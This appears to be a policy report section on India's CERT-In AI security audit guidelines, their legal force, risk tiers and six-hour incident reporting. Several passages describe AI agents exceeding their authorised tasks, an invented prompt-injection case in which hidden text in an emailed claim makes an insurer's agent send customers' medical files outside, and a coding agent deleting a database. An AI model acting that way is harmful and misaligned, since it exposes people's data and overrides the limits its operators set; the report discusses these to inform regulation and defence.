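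Even an order can be unlawful if it exceeds CERT-In's legal powers. In 2022, SnTHostings, a hosting company that also sells VPN services, challenged a CERT-In order in the Delhi High Court with help from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group. The company argued that CERT-In had gone beyond section 70B and violated customers' privacy. It objected mainly to the requirement that VPN and hosting companies record who their customers are and keep the details for at least five years. The court asked the government to reply.

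It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the merits. CERT-In still lists the Directions on its website and asks for reports within six hours. A company that stopped reporting incidents because of this lawsuit would be taking a large risk, especially since the dispute was mainly about customer records.

A company could raise the same objection if CERT-In turned the November guidelines into a direction. A direction has to serve the functions in sub-section (4), all of which concern cyber security. Testing whether someone can steal a model's training data easily fits those functions, but testing whether a recruitment model treats women fairly is much harder to fit, since a model can be biased without any breach of security. Bias and fairness are among the nine audit domains, so the company would have a reasonable argument that this part of the direction was invalid, even if the rest was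 valid.

### How guidelines become binding through others

A regulator can require the businesses it supervises to follow a CERT-In document, even if CERT-In did not make it binding. In April 2026, for example, the National Stock Exchange of India's *Cyber Security and Cyber Resilience Audit of Trading Members* (2026) set out how stockbrokers are to carry out the security audits that SEBI, the securities regulator, requires. The exchange noted that CERT-In had intended its 2025 audit guidelines as a reference, but said that regulated firms "shall follow" them, citing a SEBI circular of August 2025.

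For a stockbroker, that settles the question CERT-In had left open. The exchange also required brokers to submit audit reports for the period to March 2026 by 30 June, and reports on any corrections by 30 September. An annex lists financial penalties and disciplinary action for failures. The exchange can enforce all this through its own rules, without anyone having to prove an offence under section 70B.

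The circular came out more than six months before the November guidelines and does not adopt them by name. It refers to the 2025 guidelines as CERT-In publishes them "from time to time". That wording should cover a new edition, but it is hard to apply to a separate document with a different title.

The circular also requires the auditor, when checking how a broker keeps up with its legal duties, to list the applicable CERT-In circulars, notices, guidelines and advisories that the broker has implemented. This requirement applies to the larger and mid-size firms in SEBI's classification but not to small ones. An auditor could well include the November guidelines, and the audit report would then show a gap if the broker had done nothing about them. However, a listing requirement is weaker than an instruction to comply.

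The exchange also treats mandatory and non-mandatory points differently. For a mandatory point, the auditor checks that the broker has done what SEBI requires and records any variation. For a non-mandatory guideline, the broker may use a different safeguard if it is no weaker. A regulator that wanted to adopt the November guidelines without copying every detail could make the same distinction. A broker might then replace part of an AI audit with its own tests if it could show the auditor that the tests were as good.

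The Reserve Bank of India's supervisors have sent banks and other regulated firms their own advisory on AI-accelerated threats, which KPMG's *AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards* (2026) summarises. One clause covers defending technology against such attacks, and another covers the governance and security of AI. If the Reserve Bank and CERT-In ask for different things, a bank has a practical reason to follow the Reserve Bank first, because the Reserve Bank inspects it.

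Public bodies can make guidelines binding by requiring compliance before they buy or host a system. The National Informatics Centre, which hosts many government websites, already asks for a security certificate from an empanelled auditor before a site goes live. A state health department could similarly refuse to buy a diagnostic AI tool until the supplier showed an audit under the November guidelines. The supplier could still skip the audit, but it would lose the sale. Ministries can also instruct their departments to follow the guidelines for their own systems.

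Private contracts work similarly. A hospital that rents an AI system can require a yearly audit and access to the results, and can end the contract or claim damages if the supplier fails to provide them. Narayanan and colleagues note that some sector rules already require contracts with suppliers to cover audit rights and incident reporting. Whether a customer can get these terms depends on its bargaining power. A large bank can negotiate with a software company, but a clinic with ten staff will probably have to accept a foreign AI developer's standard terms.

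Courts could use the guidelines to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Under section 43A of the Information Technology Act, a company that negligently fails to protect sensitive personal data must compensate people who suffer a loss as a result. An agreement between the parties or another law determines what counts as reasonable security, and if neither exists, rules from 2011 apply. A contract that names the November guidelines can therefore make them the legal standard between the parties.

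If no contract mentions the guidelines, a claimant could still offer them as evidence of what a careful company does. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* makes a similar argument about CERT-In's April 2026 advisory, describing preparation for AI incidents as increasingly "a baseline compliance expectation". That advisory was also meant for individual users, so it can hardly be read as a binding order, but a court may still consult it when deciding whether a company was careless.

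A company could reasonably argue that it had already met the legal standard and did not need an AI audit as well. Under the 2011 rules, a business counts as having reasonable security if it follows an approved security standard, such as ISO 27001, and has an independent audit at least once a year. The claimant would also have to connect the missing AI audit to the loss. If the thief used a password that an employee had posted online, for example, a review of the model's fairness would not have prevented the theft.

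The Digital Personal Data Protection Act is due to replace section 43A in 2027, under the timetable the government announced in November 2025. The Act requires "reasonable security safeguards" for personal data and allows fines of up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees, but it gives victims no equivalent right to compensation. Arguments about whether a company should have followed CERT-In's guidelines would then mostly go before the new Data Protection Board.

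### A firm that skips the audit and hides the breach

A hypothetical recruitment company has 60 employees and uses AI to rank job applicants. It has no specialised cybersecurity regulator, and its contracts with clients do not mention CERT-In. In January 2027 it decides not to audit the AI system. In March an intruder breaks into the system and copies 40,000 applications. The staff discover this at 10 a.m. on a Monday, repair the fault and tell nobody.

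The company departs from the November guidelines by skipping the audit. Based on press reports, this is probably not an offence, because CERT-In had not directed the company to carry out the audit and sub-section (7) does not punish a failure to follow a guideline.

The company breaks the 2022 Directions by not reporting the theft. The theft is a data breach, which organisations must report within six hours, in this case by 4 p.m. After that, the company and its managers risk prosecution under section 70B(7). This duty applies whether or not the November guidelines are binding, because it predates them by four years. The company may also have to notify the Data Protection Board and the applicants, depending on which parts of the data protection law are in force by then.

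Suppose CERT-In learns of the theft from someone else and writes to the company under sub-section (6), demanding its logs and ordering an independent audit of the AI system. That order makes the audit, which was optional in January, compulsory for this one company. If the company still does nothing, it commits further offences.

In slightly different circumstances, the company could face consequences for skipping the audit even without such a letter. If a client's contract required an audit under the guidelines, the company would be in breach of it. If the company were a stockbroker, the exchange could discipline it for missing the security audit that SEBI requires, though so far not for missing a separate AI audit. If the data included applicants' medical records, the applicants could cite the missing audit as a sign of negligence, provided that an audit would probably have found the weakness.

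### The case for and against binding force

Those who think the guidelines are binding can argue that substance matters more than labels. Section 70B does not prescribe a form for directions or require them to be labelled as such. CERT-In is the statutory agency for cyber incidents, and it told organisations in every sector what they must do. It had also called its 2025 audit guidelines binding, and the list of audit types in that document is expressly incomplete. The November guidelines could therefore be an addition, covering AI, to a scheme that was already compulsory. A company that read these documents and did nothing would struggle to claim that it did not know what CERT-In expected.

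The opposing argument rests on the difference between sub-sections (4) and (6). Sub-section (4) lets CERT-In issue guidelines and sub-section (6) lets it give directions, but Parliament set a penalty only for disobeying directions. If any firmly worded guideline counted as a direction, the distinction would mean very little. When CERT-In issued directions in 2022, it cited the power, set a starting date and named the penalty. The November guidelines contain none of the three, according to Hindustan Times. Without a starting date, a company could not tell when it had begun to break the law.

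The second argument is stronger in a prosecution. Indian courts read criminal provisions narrowly. In *Tolaram Relumal v State of Bombay* (1954), the Supreme Court held that if a penal provision has two reasonable meanings, the court should prefer the one that spares the accused. A judge would probably hesitate to imprison a manager over a document that does not mention an offence. The first argument has more weight in a civil claim or a regulator's inspection, because the guidelines only have to show what a careful organisation would have done.

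CERT-In could remove most of the doubt with a short direction under sub-section (6) that named the AI systems it covers, the audits they need and a start date. The agency would have to defend the direction, including the parts on bias and fairness, if a company challenged it in court.

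## How the four risk tiers work and how well they sort AI systems

The four risk tiers (low, moderate, high and critical) determine how thorough an audit each AI system gets. When systems are classified correctly, the most thorough audits go to those that could do the most harm. A mistake can leave a dangerous system with only a light check, or make a company pay for a thorough audit of a harmless one.

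### The factors behind a tier

The tier depends on the severity of an incident, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity, scale and exposure of the data, and whether the organisation can recover the data or reverse the damage to it. Business Standard refers to data "impacted in the incident", as if the incident had already happened, but an organisation has to choose a tier beforehand. Its assessor therefore has to imagine an incident, and the tier depends on which one. For example, an assessor who imagines a hospital's chatbot giving the wrong visiting hours, perhaps its most likely failure, will choose a lower tier than one who imagines it leaking patients' notes, perhaps its worst.

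The last factor is also ambiguous. A backup can restore deleted records, but nothing can make a leaked medical history secret again. Some of the worst harm, such as damage to a factory or injury to a worker, may leave the company's data intact. It makes more sense to ask whether the organisation could undo the harm as a whole, so the rest of this section uses that interpretation.

The reported factors don't include how likely an incident is. Leaving this out makes sense because a company could otherwise put a system in a low tier by claiming excellent defences, which the audit should test. However, two systems that could cause equal harm get the same tier even if attackers target one every day and ignore the other.

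The list also omits connections to other systems, which CERT-In included in its June 2026 guidelines for technology suppliers. This gap is more serious because a chatbot that can reach the payroll database is more dangerous than the same chatbot without that access, even if nobody ever asks it about salaries. An assessor could count the connection under severity or exposure, but only if they think of it.

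### What a tier changes

Business Standard describes the link between tiers and audits confusingly. It says the tier was "assigned on the basis of the depth, frequency and independence of the audit", along with the documentation needed, the level of human oversight and other requirements. Taken literally, this means a company would need to know what kind of audit a system gets before it could work out the risk, and more frequent audits would make a system riskier.

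The sentence almost certainly reverses cause and effect. The article's earlier list of factors that determine the tier doesn't include audit frequency. The sentence also mentions the documentation "needed" and the "applicable" requirements, which sound like consequences of a tier. It refers to a tier "for companies" too, but CERT-In classifies AI systems, so one bank could have a low-risk chatbot and a critical payment system.

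A higher tier presumably brings deeper, more frequent and more independent audits, fuller documentation, closer human oversight and stricter monitoring. But every system is audited across the same nine domains, and organisations must report all AI security incidents within six hours, whatever the tier. According to the article, reporting requirements also vary by tier, which may refer to other reports, such as those to a company's board.

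The boundary between the moderate and high tiers matters most to small firms. Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In does not relax its standards for small firms' high-risk and critical systems, which leaves open whether they can expect some flexibility for lower-risk systems.

### Thresholds, responsibility and reclassification

Business Standard names the factors but gives no thresholds, weights or scoring rule. A company therefore can't tell whether 10,000 customer records count as large-scale data, or what to do when the factors conflict, as when a system holds no sensitive data but could cause a fatal accident. If the guidelines themselves contain rules on these points, they would settle some of the disagreements in the example below.

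CERT-In's 2025 audit guidelines already require auditors to score the severity of ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva. Auditors must also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. A self-assessment workbook for critical infrastructure operators, on IIT Kanpur's website, combines a "Risk Priority Score" for security controls with written scoring criteria. Neither method would work unchanged for AI systems, because judging a single software flaw is a much narrower task than judging everything a system might do. But CERT-In could borrow the idea of written criteria for each score.

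It is also unclear who assigns the tier. CERT-In is unlikely to classify every chatbot in India, so the job presumably falls to the organisation that uses the system. That organisation knows what the system is for and what data it handles, but it may know little about a model it rents from a foreign developer, who knows the model but not how it is used. The supplier cannot assign one tier for all uses, because the same language model could be low-risk at a company that uses it to draft advertisements and critical at a hospital that uses it to set drug doses.

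Business Standard mentions no rule on when to reclassify a system either. The most obvious reason to do so is a change in what the system can do. Suppose a company uses an AI tool to summarise emails, and the supplier then updates it so that it can also send replies. The data are the same, but the tool is now an agent, and a prompt injection attack could make it send files to a stranger. New data, a new group of users or a more capable model could also change the tier. CERT-In wants organisations to keep a traceable record of system changes, which would at least show an auditor when the organisation should have reviewed the tier.

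The October 2026 incidents are relevant to the autonomy factor because CERT-In found that AI agents had gone beyond what their assigned tasks authorised. An assessor who judged these agents by their instructions would have underestimated them. It is safer to judge an agent by everything its passwords and tools allow it to do.

### Three systems, two assessors

This example shows how far two careful assessors could differ. Meera and Arjun each score the same three AI systems on six factors, from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). The assessors, systems, scores and scoring method are invented, and CERT-In might classify such systems differently.

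Staff at an engineering company use an internal AI tool to summarise reports. It can read the company's shared drive but cannot send or change anything. Meera considers its normal use, where the worst outcome is a misleading summary that a reader can check against the original. Arjun considers all the data it can access. The drive also holds salaries and contracts, and the tool might reveal them to an employee who has no right to see them, which the company couldn't undo.

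A bank uses an AI model to decide on 500,000 personal loan applications a year, and a loan officer reviews each refusal. Meera and Arjun agree about the data and the severity. But Meera gives autonomy a 2 because the officer makes the final decision, while Arjun gives it a 4. He has found that officers spend two minutes on each case and overturn one refusal in 200, and that nobody reviews the approvals. Arjun also thinks the harm is harder to reverse than Meera does, because an apology does little for a family that lost a house over a wrong refusal.

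An electricity company lets an AI agent adjust voltage settings and switch equipment on and off within fixed limits. Both assessors give severity a 4 because a mistake could black out a city and its hospitals. Meera notes that engineers can restore the old settings within minutes. Arjun replies that a wrong setting could destroy a transformer, which may take months to replace, and that people may die during a blackout. He also scores autonomy higher than Meera does because he does not trust the agent to stay within its task.

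| Factor (Meera's score / Arjun's score) | Document summariser | Loan-approval model | Power network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| Autonomy | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| Scale of data | 1 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Exposure of data | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Difficulty of reversing harm | 1 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| Average | 1.2 / 2.3 | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.2 / 2.8 |
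| Tier if the average decides | Low / moderate | High / high | Moderate / high |
| Tier if the highest score decides | Moderate / high | High / critical | Critical / critical |

If the average score determines the tier, Meera's scores put the power network agent in the moderate tier, below the loan model, although the agent could black out a city. This is because three of the six factors concern data, and the agent handles little sensitive data. If Meera counted those three as one factor, the agent's average would rise to 2.6 and its tier to high, even though the agent hadn't changed. An organisation that wanted a lower tier could choose the scoring method that produced it.

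If the highest score decides the tier, a good score on data can't offset a possible disaster, and both assessors rate the power network agent critical. But this rule also puts other systems in higher tiers. Arjun's summariser becomes high-risk, and since many office tools can read a shared drive, a large company might have hundreds of high-risk systems and too few auditors for them.

Meera and Arjun disagree about two of the three systems under either rule, though they know the same facts and have made no careless mistakes. They differ on whether to judge a system by its normal use or by its access, and on whether an officer's signature counts as real oversight. CERT-In could settle most of this with a page of instructions and a few worked examples. A sensible rule would use severity to set a minimum tier, which the other factors could only raise. A system that could kill people would then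 always be at least high-risk.

### The European Union's list of uses

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and lighter transparency duties for others, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most remaining systems face few obligations. Unlike the EU, which bans the uses in its highest category, CERT-In lets organisations run systems in its highest tier, critical, if they meet the requirements.

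A system is high-risk mainly because of what people use it for. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists stand-alone uses, and Annex I lists product laws under which AI in a product can count as high-risk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* gives hiring tools, credit scoring and border control as examples from Annex III, and medical devices, machinery and toys as examples from Annex I. ITCKO's *EU AI Omnibus* also lists critical infrastructure under Annex III.

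The loan-approval model in the example would be high-risk in the EU because it judges whether individuals are creditworthy. Meera and Arjun could reach that answer without discussing loan officers or exposed data. The summariser would normally fall outside the list, but it could come under the hiring category if staff used it to compare job applicants. The power network agent's classification depends mainly on whether it is a "safety component", roughly a part whose failure would endanger people or property. An agent that stops equipment from overloading probably qualifies, but one that only reduces energy losses is harder to classify.

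So a list also leaves some doubt, and the Act adds an exception that requires judgement. A system with a listed use may fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment and must document it. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics or behaviour. National authorities can overrule a provider that misclassified its system, and can fine one that did so to avoid the rules.

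When the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must look at how autonomous the systems are, what data they process, how much harm they could do and how easily people could reverse the results. These factors are close to CERT-In's. But the Commission applies them once to a whole category, such as credit scoring, and every lender can then find the classification in the law. In India, each lender has to apply the factors to its own model, so two lenders may reach different conclusions about similar models.

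CERT-In's approach is better at catching dangerous systems that nobody has thought to list. An agent with administrator access to a company's entire network has no obvious place in the EU's Annex III if it only installs updates. Its autonomy and the damage it could do would point to a high tier under CERT-In's factors. This suits a security agency, since attackers care about what a system can reach, whatever its official purpose. The EU list has the wider aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It includes credit scoring largely because an unfair refusal can exclude someone from housing or other services, even if nobody hacks the model.

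Most of the EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for Annex III systems would have started six days later.

| EU rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
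| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives European standards bodies time to finish their work. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the amendments also ban more practices and make it easier to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

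India may therefore ask for audits of high-risk AI before the EU's requirements for such systems begin, though CERT-In has set no starting date. The EU delayed them because companies could not easily comply while technical details were missing. Indian companies have a similar problem if they must choose a tier without thresholds. Those that sell AI in the EU will also have to classify the same product twice, because the AI Act covers foreign suppliers that sell there.

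### The telecom regulator's draft

Telecom companies in India may also have to deal with two classifications. TRAI's October draft on the responsible use of AI, which Rai discusses as a roadmap for AI governance in India, covers only the telecom industry, but its subject is broader than security. It appears to follow the seven principles that the IT ministry's committee set out in 2025.

TRAI had already proposed sorting AI by risk in July 2023, when it recommended that the government place legally binding obligations on high-risk uses of AI that directly affect people. That test is simpler than CERT-In's and could rank systems differently. For example, a model that decides which customers get a phone on credit affects people directly, while a model that routes calls between network towers does so only if it fails, when it could leave a whole district unable to call an ambulance. The routing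 model could easily rank higher on CERT-In's factors.

A regulator that knows the industry can say which failures matter and give examples that operators recognise. The 2025 committee wanted sectors to contribute. According to PIB, it also advised India to classify AI risks using evidence of real harm and to pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. CERT-In's reported factors cover the harm and the data, but not who is harmed. A leak of 5,000 addresses would get the same score for scale whether they belonged to shoppers or to women in shelters, so the assessor would have to account for the difference under sensitivity.

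If TRAI's final text has its own risk classes, CERT-In and TRAI should publish a table showing how the two sets correspond. Otherwise, an operator whose system is moderate-risk for one agency and high-risk for the other might audit it twice or argue that the lower class should apply. Raju and Ravindran of IIT Madras argued in 2025 that the lack of a standard risk classification in India makes incident reporting unclear and inefficient. A common scale would let CERT-In check whether low-tier systems cause fewer serious incidents.

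### How consistently people judge risk

CERT-In's tiers are too new for anyone to have measured how consistently people apply them. The closest evidence is on how people apply the EU's categories and score software flaws.

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 business AI systems under the EU's draft AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The study measured how often the rules gave no clear answer, not how often assessors disagreed. The sample was not random, and the final Act differs from the draft. Still, the draft listed the uses it covered, and general factors without thresholds would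 probably leave at least as much room for doubt.

A scoring formula does not guarantee agreement either. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) reports that 196 CVSS users judged several parts of the score inconsistently, even for some of the most widespread types of software flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings from before. These inconsistencies arose even though the users had experience with CVSS, which has published definitions and a fixed formula. AI systems are harder to describe than individual flaws, though four broad tiers should hide some of the small differences that appear on CVSS's scale from 0 to 10.

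CERT-In could test at little cost whether auditors apply the tiers consistently, by sending descriptions of 20 AI systems to 30 empanelled auditors, asking each auditor to assign every system a tier, and publishing how often they agreed. If auditors split between moderate and high, the definitions of those two tiers need more work.

### Whether firms will grade themselves too low

Even clear definitions would not help if companies had good reason to misapply them, and a lower tier means a lighter and presumably cheaper audit. A manager who has to choose between moderate and high for a borderline system a week before launch will feel some pressure to pick moderate. The manager can do this in good faith by making assumptions like Meera's and writing them down.

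New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful comparison. Since July 2023, it has required employers to commission a bias audit and publish the results if they use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, which leaves employers a lot of room to decide that theirs don't count. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and the required notices to applicants from 13. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and outsiders could not tell them from employers that had ignored the law. The figures show that compliance is very hard to check when companies decide whether a rule applies to them and nobody else sees their reasoning, though they don't prove that employers classified their tools dishonestly.

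Some companies also have reasons to classify a system too high. If a system that a bank called low-risk leaks a million records, the label will look bad in court and in the newspapers, so a careful compliance officer may prefer a higher tier. A supplier may want a strict audit to show its customers. These motives are probably strongest in large, closely regulated firms. A company that expects incidents to go unnoticed, as the October intrusions did, has less to fear from a wrong label.

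Audits are more independent for systems in the high and critical tiers, so a company that wrongly puts a system in the low tier may get a less independent audit. The usual argument that an independent auditor will correct a tier that is too low therefore works for systems already in the high or critical tier, but is weaker for those that should be there and are not.

Even an outside auditor may hesitate to contradict the client who pays the bill. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a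 central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Assigning a risk tier takes more judgment than measuring pollution, so an auditor who wants to please a client would find a wrong tier easier to defend than a false reading.

CERT-In's 2025 audit guidelines deal with part of this problem. Mondaq's *The new CERT-In audit guidelines* notes that contracts for auditing critical or widely used applications should last two to three years, which makes it harder to replace an auditor after one unwelcome report. But the contract must let the audited organisation stop the audit and choose another firm if the auditor's credibility becomes doubtful. This clause protects clients from incompetent auditors, and it could also help a company drop an auditor who wanted to move its system from moderate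 to high risk, unless CERT-In asked for the reasons.

Independent audits can correct a risk tier that was set too low only if someone independent checks the tier itself, including for systems in the lowest tier. An auditor could pick low-risk systems at random from the organisation's full list of AI systems and compare their permissions with the written reasons for their tier. CERT-In can also use its power to demand information to see those reasons, and it could do so routinely whenever a serious incident report involves a low-risk system.

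## Reporting AI security incidents within six hours

CERT-In's six-hour limit applies to AI systems in every risk tier, so an organisation that chose the wrong tier still has to report on time. CERT-In introduced the limit in its 2022 *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*. Before then, according to Hunton's *India to require cybersecurity incident reporting within six hours*, organisations only had to report an incident "within a reasonable time".

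### Who reports, and which incidents

The 2022 Directions apply to service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government bodies. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*, published about three weeks later, explains these terms. Partnerships and sole traders count as companies for this purpose, so a consultant who works alone has the same duty to report incidents as a bank. Private citizens have no duty to report.

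Whoever notices an incident must report it. If an attacker steals a shop's customer data from a contractor's servers and both companies notice, both must report the theft, and neither can pass the duty to the other by contract. Promising a customer confidentiality doesn't remove the duty either. The law firm Linklaters expected this rule to produce several reports of the same incident, and thought CERT-In might want that. Duplicate reports can be useful because the contractor may know how the intruder got in, while the shop knows whose data was stolen.

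CERT-In also says the Directions apply to "any entity whatsoever" in matters of cyber incidents, and it refers foreign firms to section 75 of the Information Technology Act, which covers offences committed abroad that involve a computer in India. On a literal reading, a foreign AI developer that finds its agent has entered an Indian firm's system during a test must tell CERT-In within six hours of noticing. Yet in October 2026 CERT-In described such disclosures by AI companies as voluntary. It may think the duty does not apply to a foreign developer whose own systems were not attacked, or it may have preferred not to threaten companies that were cooperating.

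An annexure to the Directions lists 20 types of incident that organisations must report. They include unauthorised access to systems or data, data breaches, data leaks, ransomware, attacks on payment systems and fake mobile apps. The 20th type covers attacks and malicious or suspicious activity affecting systems related to "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". In its FAQ, CERT-In gives the example of attackers who feed a model deceptive data or manipulate its surroundings to make it malfunction.

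A weakness that nobody has exploited does not have to be reported within six hours. When an auditor finds that a bank's chatbot is open to prompt injection, for example, the deadline applies only if there are signs that someone has already used the flaw.

The FAQ also narrows what is urgent. To fall under the six-hour limit, an incident should be on the list and also meet at least one of these criteria:

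- it is severe and affects public information infrastructure;
- it is a data breach or leak;
- it is large in scale or of a very frequent kind, such as intrusions into computers and websites;
- it affects people's safety.

### What the November guidelines add

Attacks on AI systems have therefore been reportable since 2022. Most break-ins by AI agents have been reportable too, because the list covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program.

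The November guidelines may widen the duty to report. According to Business Standard, CERT-In wants reports of "all AI-related security incidents", and the newspaper mentions no threshold of severity. Taken literally, this includes a failed attempt to trick a canteen chatbot into revealing its instructions. Under the 2022 FAQ, a company could reasonably treat such an attempt as too minor for the six-hour limit, since no data leaked and nobody was in danger. A popular chatbot may face hundreds of these attempts a day, so CERT-In needs to say whether the older criteria still apply.

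The wording may also cover damage by an organisation's own AI when there is no attacker. Suppose a coding agent misinterprets an instruction and deletes a customer database. The deletion fits CERT-In's general definition of a cyber security incident, which includes unauthorised changes to data, but no item in the 2022 annexure clearly covers it. By contrast, CERT-In already treats accidental leaks as reportable, even when a user's mistake or a badly configured system causes them.

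In practice, the larger change may be that auditors check an organisation's readiness to report in advance. CERT-In lists incident response among the requirements for effective assurance, so an AI auditor will presumably ask whether the organisation could report an incident within six hours. Under the 2022 Directions alone, the question might not come up until after an attack.

### The start of the clock and the first report

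The six hours begin when the organisation notices the incident or someone else tells the organisation about it. CERT-In does not define noticing, which could mean the moment software raises an alarm, an employee reads it, or the employee confirms that something is wrong. CERT-In's definition of an incident includes "suspected" events, which counts against waiting for confirmation but does not settle whether an unread alarm starts the six hours.

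Organisations can report by email, telephone or fax. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the initial notification must give the nature of the incident, the date and time it was detected, the systems or data affected, and the immediate steps taken. A more detailed report may have to describe the categories of data and people affected and any further repairs, and name a contact for CERT-In.

According to CERT-In's FAQ, an organisation that still lacks some of this information after six hours can send what it has and supply the rest "within reasonable time". This allowance matters because, in the Directions, CERT-In also asks organisations to provide their logs with the report, which could by itself take longer than six hours for a large cloud system.

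### One incident from first alert to report

In this invented example, an insurance company lets an AI agent open emailed claims, look up customers' files and send replies. On 2 March an attacker submits a claim with hidden text telling the agent to copy other customers' medical files to an outside address. The agent does so for three weeks before the insurer's monitoring software detects the unusual number of attachments on 23 March.

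| Time on 23 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.10 a.m. | The software raises an alert, but nobody is on duty |
| 8.30 a.m. | An analyst arrives and reads it |
| 9.15 a.m. | The analyst sees medical files going to an unknown address and cuts off the agent's email access |
| 10.00 a.m. | The security chief and a lawyer decide that they must report the breach |
| 11.30 a.m. | The team has found 400 stolen files but does not know why the agent sent them |
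| 12.15 p.m. | The insurer emails its first report to CERT-In |
| 2.30 p.m. | Six hours have passed since the analyst read the alert |

If the six hours ran from when the analyst read the alert, the insurer reported with more than two hours to spare. If they ran from the alert itself, the deadline was 8.10 a.m., before anyone had come to work, and the report was four hours late. To be sure of meeting the deadline under either reading, an insurer would have to keep someone on call overnight.

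The first report can be short. The insurer says that an AI agent sent at least 400 medical files to an outsider, that its software detected this at 2.10 a.m., that it has disconnected the agent from email, and that it does not yet know the cause. Two days later it finds the hidden text, raises the total to 1,200 files and sends CERT-In an update.

Besides CERT-In, the insurer must inform its own regulator and perhaps the police, and its contracts may require it to notify business partners. Once the relevant parts of the data protection law are in force, it will also have to notify the Data Protection Board. Khaitan & Co (2026) wrote that such deadlines "effectively collapse into a single response window", and advised companies to choose the response team beforehand and involve lawyers at once. A company that starts looking for the right form only after an attack will lose much of its six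 hours.

If the insurer had no monitoring software, the agent might leak files for a year without the insurer missing the deadline, because the six hours start only when it notices the incident. Asked about incidents that stay undetected for a long time, CERT-In said organisations should have proper security controls and report within six hours of noticing. A competitor with good monitoring would therefore have to report a similar leak, while the insurer would not. The reporting rule doesn't make organisations look for intruders, which is one reason CERT-In also asks for continuous monitoring.

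### The industry's objections in 2022

The technology industry objected to the six-hour limit within days. On 5 May 2022 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, Facebook, IBM and Cisco, wrote to CERT-In's director, Sanjay Bahl. ITI asked for a revision and a wider consultation, according to The Hindu's *Global tech industry body seeks revision in India's directive* (2022). The Record's *Tech trade group comes out against Indian cybersecurity law over reporting mandate* (2022) reported that ITI thought the Directions might "actually undermine cybersecurity in India". Later that month, 11 business groups from India's main trading partners sent the government a joint letter. *CERT-In's Requirements May Make it Difficult to do Business in India* (Rekhi, 2022) lists the US Chamber of Commerce, techUK and Digital Europe among them.

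Their main complaint was that six hours was too little time to establish the facts. BSA, an association of software companies, argued that an organisation's understanding of an incident is "often vague and fluid" during the first 24 to 72 hours, the news site Entrackr reported. It wanted a 72-hour limit. BSA's India manager, Venkatesh Krishnamoorthy, said the rules would "undermine incident investigation and response" (Schaffer, 2022, *Industry Says New Indian Cyber Regs Go Way Too Far*). The same few specialists may have to stop the attacker, find out what happened and answer CERT-In.

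Allowing incomplete reports answers much of this objection. In the example above, the insurer's first report contained four facts that its staff already had and could write down in minutes. The objection is stronger if CERT-In responds by demanding logs and explanations during the attack. The Directions let CERT-In set the deadline for such information and ask for it in a form "up to and including near real-time".

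A second complaint, from ITI, was that the list of incidents to report was far too broad, partly because it included scanning and probing, in which outsiders test systems for open entry points. Computers on the internet face this constantly. CERT-In's list includes scanning only when it is "targeted" at critical systems, but a company often cannot tell whether a scan was aimed at it. If every firm reported every scan, CERT-In could miss the serious cases.

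The government responded with the severity criteria in the FAQ. A comment on Conventus Law, a legal news site, suggested going further, with an impact threshold below which incidents would not need to be reported. This would reduce trivial reports, but an organisation may not know within six hours how many records an intruder has read.

The business groups also disliked having different rules in different countries. They warned in their joint letter that the Directions would make approaches to cybersecurity less consistent, harming India and its allies, and might "make it more difficult for companies to do business in India", as Udayavani's *New cyber security rule to make doing business in India tougher* reported. For example, a company with customers in India and Germany would have to report the same break-in on two timetables and in two formats.

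Different deadlines are inconvenient, but a company can usually obey both laws, because a report made within six hours also meets a 72-hour limit. A real conflict could arise over evidence, since logs may contain personal data about Europeans and EU law restricts sending such data abroad. Asked about a version of this conflict for its FAQ, CERT-In replied only that existing confidentiality requirements had not changed, which does not tell a company what to do when Indian law requires it to provide a log that EU law protects.

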